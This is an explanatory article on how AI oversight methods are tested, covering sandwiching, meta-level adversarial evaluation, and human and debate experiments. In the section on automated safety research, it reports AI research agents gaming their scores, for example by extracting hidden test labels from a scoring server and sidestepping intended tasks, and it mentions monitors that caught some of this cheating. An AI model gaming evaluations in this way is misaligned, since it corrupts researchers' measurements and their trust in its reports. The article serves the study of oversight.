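# Sandwiching and meta-level adversarial evaluation: two ways to test an AI oversight method

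## Why an oversight method has to be tested

In AI safety research, an oversight method is a procedure for judging what an AI system produces. The judge may be a person, a person helped by other AI systems, or a weaker AI system. Developers use the judgements to train a model and to decide whether to trust a given piece of its work. Judging becomes hard when the model is more capable than its judge. Supervision meant to stay reliable in that situation is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an open problem with many proposed solutions and little experimental work. Testing whether a proposed method works is a separate problem, and researchers have two main experimental designs for it, sandwiching and meta-level adversarial evaluation.

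An oversight method can reward flawed work. For example, a company has a language model write software for the data centre where it runs its AI systems. The model submits a change of two thousand lines containing a security hole that the engineer reviewing it has neither the time nor the knowledge to find. The engineer reads the change, runs the tests, asks a second model to look for bugs, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The training process turns the approval into a reward, a number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase, and adjusts the model so that it produces more work of the kind the engineer approves.

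This mistake does harm in two ways. It enters training as a wrong reward, which makes similar security holes more likely in later code. It also lets this hole into the data centre, where an attacker or the model itself could use it. Either harm can occur without the other. A company that has finished training can still approve a dangerous change, and training in a sealed environment can teach a bad habit even if no flawed code reaches a real machine.

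In this example, the engineer is the overseer, which is the person, model or team that gives the judgement. The oversight method is the whole process, including the tests, the second model's report and the rule that turns a verdict into a reward. A policy is a model with the behaviour that training has given it. One base model can be trained into many policies, including one that writes sound code and one that deliberately inserts flaws. Ground truth is the best available knowledge of whether an output is good. In a test of an oversight method, experimenters withhold it from the overseer and use it only for scoring.

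Suppose a policy is trained on rewards from an overseer. Let R be the reward for an output, G its true value on the same scale, and E = R − G the overseer's error. The policy's average reward is its average G plus its average E. The learning algorithm receives only the sum, so training can raise the reward either by improving the work or by increasing how much the overseer overrates it. Random errors largely cancel over many judgements, but systematic errors do not, because training can shift the policy towards outputs that the overseer overrates.

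For the same reason, a high accuracy figure offers less protection than it may seem to. Suppose the model submits a hundred changes, ten of which contain a hole, and the engineer approves every sound change and rejects nine of the flawed ones. The engineer is right 99 times in 100, but the model still earns full reward for the flawed change that was approved. If further training weeds out the kinds of hole that the engineer catches, only the kinds that the engineer misses will remain, and the old accuracy figure will no longer apply. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly expect training to concentrate the mistakes in AI-written safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

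### The methods that researchers test

Most other oversight methods build on training from human feedback. People compare or grade a model's outputs, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The learning algorithm then trains the original model to score well with the reward model. The method assumes that people can tell which output is better.

Critique adds an assistant model that points out possible flaws before the person gives a grade. Critique helps if recognising a flaw is easier than finding one, and if the person can dismiss an objection that sounds right but is wrong.

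In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who typically knows less about the question than they do. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. One side usually has to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can. Bowman and colleagues regard this as an advantage for experiments, because the judge then faces a difficult case even when the model is normally well behaved. Prompting a model to play both parts only approximates the full method, which trains the debaters to win.

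In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides after hearing only that side. Researchers use it mostly as a baseline for debate, to measure how much the second debater contributes.

Recursive oversight applies assistance in layers. In recursive reward modelling and related methods, people supervise a model with the help of a critique assistant, then supervise the assistant in the same way. Other versions break a hard question into parts that a person can judge, then combine the judgments. Bowkis and colleagues warn that experts will still disagree about some of the parts, but they think the breakdown is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

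In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model stands in for human overseers, and a stronger model stands in for a future system that knows more than they do. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains it, the weak "teacher" model gives the strong one examples of answers it judges to be good, and the experimenters measure how well the strong model performs after training on them. The usual score is the gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its best possible performance.

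Each of these methods depends on a factual assumption, for example that judges see through bad arguments more often than they fall for them, or that a strong student will not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. Such an assumption may hold for one model and task but fail for another. A judge who does well on debates about a short story may do badly on debates about a cryptographic protocol.

### The circularity

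The most direct way to test an oversight method is to compare the overseer's verdicts with the right answers. But the company in the example wants better oversight for code that nobody can fully check. If somebody could check it cheaply, the company would use that person's verdicts instead of the method. So experimenters have to test the method on problems where somebody knows the answer, and then argue that the result carries over to problems where nobody does.

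In most engineering, developers can also release a product and see what breaks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this option isn't available for aligning very capable systems, because developers may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after they have deployed a dangerous model. Bowman and colleagues therefore set the goal that people should be able to align a model correctly on the first attempt, without an expert to tell them whether they succeeded.

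Attempts to automate peer review show how easily a judge can look reliable when it hasn't been properly tested. A dependable AI reviewer would be valuable because developers could use its verdicts as rewards to train better research agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* describes how several AI reviewing tools rejected two papers written by AI agents. Both papers deserved rejection, but the set included no good paper, so the experiment could not distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything. *MLReplicate (2026)* compared automated ratings with those of human reviewers on ten AI-written papers and found a correlation of only 0.29. The human reviewers had reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations, so a good judge would have had many flaws to find. Ten papers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result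 does not support replacing human ratings with automated ones.

Suitable test tasks exist because knowledge is unevenly spread. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that a specialist can judge easily but a layperson cannot, or research finished after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results and the model does not. Medicine is the standard example of this unevenness. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a great deal of outdated and debunked material. People without medical training could try to get only sound advice from it, and clinicians could then judge whether they had succeeded.

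### Two questions about the same method

Sandwiching uses that kind of arrangement. The name refers to the model's position between overseers who know less than it does and experts who know more. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental programme. The overseers train or use the model with the oversight method and no expert help, and the experts then assess the results. The experiment tests whether ordinary training or use under this oversight produces good results.

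Meta-level adversarial evaluation tests whether a bad policy could look as good to the overseer as a good one. A red team, the people or models on the attacking side, deliberately trains a model to do badly while still earning the overseer's approval, and the experimenters measure how much damage the model can do before the approval drops. The evaluation is called "meta-level" because the red team looks for policies that make the oversight method fail, whereas an ordinary red team looks for inputs that make a model fail.

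The two tests can give different results. In the data-centre example, training might produce a model that writes honest code, and a sandwiching experiment would show a good outcome even though the engineer would also have approved code with the hole. An adversarial test would look for that failure. An overseer who approves nothing will never pass a harmful change, but will also never train a useful programmer. Such an overseer could do very well on the adversarial test, while sandwiching would reveal that the training had failed.

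### AI agents in safety research

Developers now have much more AI work to judge than they did when researchers first proposed these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that entered its codebase. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September that the company credits Claude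 with leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. The underlying Anthropic document, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that the public be able to track how well people oversee the agents' actions, as well as how much of the research AI does and where computing power goes.

Part of this work is safety research. In the project Anthropic described in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

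The agents also cheated, in several ways that Wen, Qiu and colleagues list in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to learn whether it worked, when they were supposed to predict this. Some agents extracted hidden test labels from the scoring server by submitting each possible label for a single example, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing which submission scored higher. These tricks raised the score (R in the notation above) without a matching gain in what the researchers cared about. The researchers had not predicted any of them. They caught and disqualified the entries, but they did so in a deliberately simple environment with a single objective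 measure of success, a measure that most safety research lacks.

In a follow-up project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. They picked these faults partly because public benchmarks could show whether a fix worked. But the agents produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them, so the team relied on AI monitors to read the agents' code. One monitor went through about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but adds that this may not be true of future models. To learn how many attempts the monitor missed, someone would need transcripts in which they already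 knew where the cheating was.

For now, people can follow what the agents propose. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They expect that if developers keep rewarding research agents for results alone, the agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

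## How a sandwiching experiment works

In her 2021 proposal, Ajeya Cotra observed that language models seemed to have knowledge that people could not easily get out of them. For example, when someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 about their symptoms, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might, instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra wanted researchers to practise drawing out such abilities when the people supervising a model are less capable in the subject than the model is.

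She was most interested in "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks that no simple program can score. Examples are giving health advice and writing summaries or stories, which all need a judge. The board game Go is not fuzzy, because a computer can count wins and losses. The program AlphaGo Zero learned from those results to play better than any person, and nobody had to judge its moves.

In a sandwiching experiment on such a task, researchers look for a way to help people who know less than the model reproduce the judgements of people who know more than it does. In Cotra's coding example, software engineers first fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who can't program then try to get equally good functions out of the model using their own process. In her question-answering example, specialists in a field such as economics or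 physics train a model to write long answers, and people who know very little about the field try to match the result. For translation between English and French, people fluent in both languages set the standard, and people who speak only one, with at most a dictionary for the other, try to meet it. Cotra expected the less capable group to need several kinds of help at once, including models that explain technical terms and ways of splitting a problem among many people.

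Cotra's design leaves software engineers out of the training to recreate the position of people who supervise a model when nobody better informed is available. It would be a bad way to build a product, because a company that employs software engineers would have them train the model.

### The roles and the two loops

Bowman and colleagues' version of the experiment has three roles. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to get it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most or all of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The experts can supervise the model properly, and their evaluation sets an upper limit on the quality of supervision in the experiment.

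The non-experts may question the model, train it, compare its answers with one another or have two copies of it debate. They may not get help from the experts or use anything experts have already written, so in the medical example they cannot open a textbook. The model has learned from textbooks, but the non-experts can get that knowledge only through the model, and they have no easy way to be sure its answers are right.

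In the inner loop, the non-experts apply the oversight method, look at how the model behaves, adjust their approach and try again. They stop when they are convinced the model does the task well. The decision to stop is part of the test, because a method that convinces people too early would lead them to deploy a bad model.

In the outer loop, the experts examine the model that the non-experts have accepted and compare it with one trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the oversight method based on the result, and the inner loop starts again. At the end, the researchers judge whether any method of the type under study is good enough for the task. If none is, they should be able to report how often the methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

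The experts are a temporary aid. The goal is to complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt without them, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. A method that needs five rounds of expert correction to reach a good result has not met that goal, although the corrected version might meet it on a new task.

### What makes a task suitable

The researchers need a score they trust more than they trust the overseers. An exam has an answer key, but on fuzzy tasks even experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research, judging how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Misjudging this could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. If two experts agree on only 80% of such questions, and an overseer also agrees with each of them 80% of the time, the researchers cannot tell whether the overseer is worse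 than an expert. Some disagreements come from values. When experts and non-experts want different things from a piece of advice, a mismatch between their verdicts does not show that the non-experts lacked knowledge.

One way to score a fuzzy task is to break the desired result into a checklist. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used this method for documents that specify what a new website should do. They compiled detailed specifications of real websites and treated each one as what an imaginary user wanted. The user, usually played by a language model, made a vague one-line request and then answered the system's multiple-choice and ranking questions. Another language model, standing in for the expert, counted how many of the original requirements appeared in the finished document. This makes the score repeatable, but its accuracy depends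 on the checklist and the model that applies it. A serious flaw that breaks no listed requirement doesn't lower the score.

The non-experts must also know less than the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants from the results because both had beaten the model's best score without help. This kept the task valid but made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless. Overseers with some knowledge can distort the results less visibly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people can do well by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, for an expected score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the overseer knows and on the others. By copying the model on every unfamiliar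 question, the overseer reaches 82%, which beats both the person and the model alone, even though the overseer has caught none of the model's mistakes on those questions.

The experts in a sandwiching experiment must know more than the model, and new models can close this gap quickly. GPQA is a set of science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking of models on a version of the test, had a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Researchers can still grade answers with the answer key, but experts who score 70% can't serve as the standard for a model that scores above 90%. Cotra foresaw this problem and suggested giving the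 experts the same AI assistance as the non-experts. A good method should then make the difference in expertise between the two groups matter less.

Finally, the researchers need evidence that the model can do better than it does by default. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it performs well after a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data or adding a few worked examples to the prompt. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable but performs poorly when simply asked. Experts can check for capability by training a copy of the model on their own answers. If that copy also does badly, researchers can learn little about oversight from a failed sandwiching experiment, because the model may not have been able to do better. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relied on the weaker evidence that people using the model did better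 than the model alone. The overseers' own knowledge could produce the same improvement.

### Two common relaxations

The full protocol is resource-intensive because it needs a model that non-experts can retrain, experts who are available after every attempt, and enough participants to give a stable average. Bowman and colleagues therefore propose starting with two simplifications and removing them once some methods look promising.

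The first is to keep the model fixed. Participants can talk to it but cannot fine-tune it or inspect its internal workings, and the researchers score the answers that the person and the model reach together. A failure is hard to interpret, because fine-tuning might have succeeded. Bowman and colleagues consider a success nearly as strong as one in the full protocol, since developers could then train the model on the joint answers. That seems too generous when the developers plan to use the overseer's verdicts as rewards. A fixed model does not adapt to its overseer's mistakes, so a success with one is better evidence about using a model than about training it.

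The other simplification replaces the experts with stored labels, such as the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test. Researchers can then score thousands of answers at almost no cost. But they can no longer compare their results with a model trained by experts, so they don't know how well good supervision could have done. They also can't use most fuzzy tasks, because a stored label requires a question with a settled answer. With a label, they can confirm that an overseer was right to reject a piece of work, but not that the overseer found the real flaw. Bowman and colleagues also acknowledge that their model had already had some training on this kind of task, because multiple-choice questions are common on the web.

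Another concession in their experiment affects the inner loop. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a model whose abilities exceed anyone's expertise would not have this feedback, so they would have to work out for themselves when their method had become reliable.

### The share of the gap recovered

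Sandwiching experiments can use the same score as weak-to-strong supervision, the gap recovered. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined the measure and likened their set-up to sandwiching. With human overseers, the formula becomes:

gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

Suppose people who can't program judge whether each of 200 code changes contains a security flaw, and half of them do. Unaided, they judge 60% correctly. With the oversight method they reach 84%, and experts reach 90%. The method therefore recovers (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 80% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the experts' accuracy.

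The overseers still make 32 mistakes, and the figure of 0.8 does not depend on which ones. With one method, they might reject 30 sound changes and approve 2 flawed ones. With another, they might reject 2 sound changes and approve 30 flawed ones. If a needless rejection costs $100 and a security hole costs $100,000, the mistakes cost about $200,000 under the first method and $3 million under the second. Researchers can put costs into the formula in place of accuracy, but the result is still an average, which can look good even if one of the remaining mistakes is catastrophic.

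The formula also leaves out the model's own score. If the model alone would have judged 84% of the changes correctly, the overseers could have recovered the same 0.8 by always copying its answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore want experiments to show that an oversight method beats simply deferring to the model.

When the gap is small, the fraction recovered becomes unstable. In one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model scored 11.6% on a set of mathematics problems and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 12.6%. One extra correct answer per hundred would have moved the fraction recovered from 0 to 1. On two other tests, the same weak model outscored the strong model trained on correct answers, whose score was meant to be the ceiling, so the fraction recovered had no valid value.

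The gap recovered also depends on the choice of baseline. Zhou and colleagues report a 54% relative improvement for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro over a free-form conversation with the user, from 0.359 of the requirements satisfied to 0.554. If an expert could satisfy every requirement, which the study did not measure, the gap recovered would be 0.30. But a coding tool built on Gemini scored 0.464 working from the one-line request, without asking the user anything. Measured from that baseline, the gap recovered would be 0.17.

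### Overfitting through the outer loop

Each time the experts score a result, the researchers learn something about the experts' answers. If the scores show that the non-experts trust the model's arithmetic too much, the researchers may add a rule against trusting it. The next group of non-experts never speaks to an expert, but its instructions now contain expert knowledge. The rule may help with the questions in the experiment but be useless on a task where the model makes other kinds of mistakes.

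Reporting only the best-scoring version of a method can inflate its score, even if no version is better than the others. Suppose the researchers try 20 versions on 100 questions each, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points up or down, and if these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%. With unaided overseers at 60% and experts at 90%, the apparent gap recovered rises from 0.67 to 0.9.

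*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for any held-out test data that analysts use repeatedly. One of its arguments limits the risk of a misleading score by counting the possible sequences of earlier results. If a method is chosen in advance and tested on 500 randomly drawn questions, a standard statistical bound puts the chance that its score exceeds its true accuracy by ten percentage points or more at no more than exp(−2 × 500 × 0.1²), or about 0.005%. If the researchers have instead revised the method over ten rounds, and the experts told them only "pass" or "fail" each time, the verdicts can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, each of which might have led to a different method. The bound therefore grows by a factor of 1,024, to about 5%. If the experts release the exact number of correct answers each time, there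 are roughly 10²⁷ possible sequences of results, and the bound becomes too large to guarantee anything.

These are worst cases, and reusing a test has sometimes distorted results less in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had used for years. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but repeated use of the old ones explained little or none of the drop, and models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. The paper's explanation is that the models were similar to one another, and the same may be true of oversight methods. Versions of one method will tend to fail on the same questions, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than the calculation with 20 independent versions assumes.

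Anthropic's automated research project is a less reassuring precedent, because its AI agents searched much harder for a high score. Wen and colleagues let the agents submit results for scoring as often as they liked, and acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a tuning set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the cap was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder questions from the same field did not reliably expose the problem, because some methods that exploited quirks of the mathematics and coding data did well on those too.

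The usual protection is to exclude some material from development. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat data to mathematics and coding. One worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

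## What sandwiching has shown with human overseers

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They used one of the simplest oversight methods, in which people chat with an AI assistant and then decide for themselves what to believe. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, fine-tuned to be helpful. It often got hard questions wrong, so the participants had to work out when to trust it.

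### The 2022 experiment

The participants answered four-option questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals, and many of its questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had five minutes, so they could only skim. The model had the whole story in its input, and the participants could ask it where to look.

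Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from the MMLU group, who had scored 84% unaided, and one from the QuALITY group, who had scored 89% unaided. Each human score below is an average over the other four people in the group.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
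|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

For the best-prompting scores, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning 20 times per question and kept the version that a reward model rated highest.

People who could talk to the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The expert scores are rough, though. The MMLU score is the test creators' guess at how well a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY score comes from teams of people who read without a time limit. A stricter calculation measures the gap to experts from the best model score instead of the unaided human score. Participants closed 40% of that gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY, which they could not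 have done by copying the best-prompted model.

The participants also rated their confidence, which rose with the model's help from an average of 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the researchers pooled the four people's answers, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy reached 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY. But many of the wrong pooled answers had the maximum confidence of 99%. On MMLU, 84 pooled answers had that confidence and only 81% of them were right, so they included about 16 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, 89 had it and 88% were right, so they included about 11 of the 14 errors. A company that rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors.

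The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which could have inflated their scores. But their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so they seem to have learned little from this feedback after the early questions.

Participants wrote in their notes that they came to trust the model on facts and definitions, and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for background facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others cleared the conversation between questions and asked the model whether each option was true or false, to check whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the story. If these habits produced the improvement, people had learned to catch some of the mistakes made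 by a model that knew more than they did.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia and colleagues tested that explanation using transcripts from the 2022 experiment and from a later replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants sent the model more messages before wrong answers (5.6 on average) than before right ones (4.5), and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. In the replication, the averages were 5.8 messages before a wrong answer and 3.6 before a right one.

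Questioning the model may still have helped a little, because hard questions can lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from participants using a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

Let k be the share of questions the overseer knows and m the model's accuracy. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the overseer knows and on the others, the strategy scores k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) more than the model alone. In the earlier example, with k at 40% and m at 70%, the gain was 12 points. The gain falls to 4 points if the model's accuracy rises to 90%, and to 0.4 points at 99%.

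In practice the gain could disappear sooner, because it comes entirely from questions that the overseer can answer and the model gets wrong. Once a model has learned everything the overseer knows, no such questions remain. The overseer would then accept all of the model's mistakes, even if the model were still wrong on a third of the questions the overseer can't answer.

The formula fits the 2022 result on MMLU surprisingly well. If people either know an answer or guess blindly among four options, an unaided score of 57% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying a model that is 57% accurate on the rest would raise their score to 76%, and they scored 75%. The match is this close partly by luck, because people also have hunches and the model was probably more accurate on the questions that people found easy. Still, copying the model whenever they didn't know the answer could explain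 the whole improvement, even if nobody caught the model in an error.

The QuALITY result is harder to explain this way. The same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and answer accuracy. They point out that the strategy would have helped little on this test, because participants had no time to read the story and so rarely knew the answer already. But participants could check a quotation against the text within seconds. The result is therefore better evidence about tasks where people can check a model's claims against a source they trust than about tasks where they have no such source.

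### Questions that people could not already answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that few people have studied. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after questioning GPT-3.5 about them. They received advice based on the techniques that had seemed to work in 2022. Each person got three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered wrongly. Talking to the model raised the participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its direct answers would have scored 75%.

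The participants introduced more errors than they corrected. They got 72 of the 192 questions right where the model's direct answer was wrong. On the 576 questions where the direct answer was right, they failed to choose it about 100 times. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

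Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before they began. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the experiment could not establish that the two protocols differed in their overall effect on accuracy. On the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, the participants who had seen both arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

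The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. For a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying, for example, the list suggested looking up the two candidate verbs.

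GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers who had the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. People working alone were about as accurate as the model, but combining the two did not improve accuracy. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so its results cannot show whether seeing the AI's answer made the freelancers less accurate.

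The freelancers gave a probability for each option before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it and after doing their research. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose again during the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One person, unable to settle a legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research still helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

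A search that finds nothing wrong with an answer is evidence for that answer only to the extent that the search would have exposed an error. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong, and 20 minutes of research exposes a fifth of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 75% to 79%. In this experiment, the searches were often poorly aimed. Specialists reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer. An engineer who spends 20 minutes looking for a security hole without knowing where such holes usually are has much the same problem.

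The results fit a wider pattern in research on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments. It found that when people were better at a task than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. But when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

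### Debates before human judges

A person who doesn't know where to look for an error might do better if a second AI has a reason to point it out. Early experiments on debate supported this. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the same comparison with language models as the debaters. In both studies, human judges were more accurate after a debate. Many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out. In the 2024 study, the judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than after a consultancy.

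These experiments left important conditions untested. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters' advantage came from having information that the judges lacked, and the questions came from a single domain. A future model might instead have the same information as its judge and understand it better. Michael and colleagues note that their judges began with no strong opinion about the answer. The researchers also expect that on some questions the best arguments on both sides could be too complex for a judge to follow, so the debate would end in a stalemate.

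Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. The judges had to decide which of two outputs a given function would produce. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the team ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Such debaters would make the judges look better than they are, because a judge can pick the right answer by noticing which argument is weaker, and would lose that clue against a more skilful liar.

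Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. The judges answered, discussed the claim with GPT-4o for three rounds, and answered again. GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and a single assigned side, which was right about half the time, in the consultancies.

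The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. If experts are right about every claim, debate closed about 19% of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and the experts'. The difference between the methods came mostly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate and fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Consultancy led these judges to abandon a correct answer in 23% of their sessions, compared with 9% for debate. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and although their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, that difference could have been due to chance.

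Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate, though they remained overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who was right as often as the debate judges but always stated 70% confidence would have scored 0.21, so the judges' confidence was still of little use for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

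Recchia also co-authored a study of this method's limits, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing people with simple deference

When a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, experimenters can see how judges respond to both good and bad advice. But a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%, so a method can beat this baseline and still be of little practical use. People usually ask a model for the answer it considers best, and a capable model is right much more than half the time. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. If the model chooses which side to argue, researchers call the arrangement open consultancy.

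The results of Rahman and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges were right in about 84% of consultancy sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 72%, slightly better than the 70% they scored after debates. Always agreeing with the consultant would have scored 75%. The judges might have reacted differently to a consultant they knew to be more reliable, so the 72% figure is uncertain.

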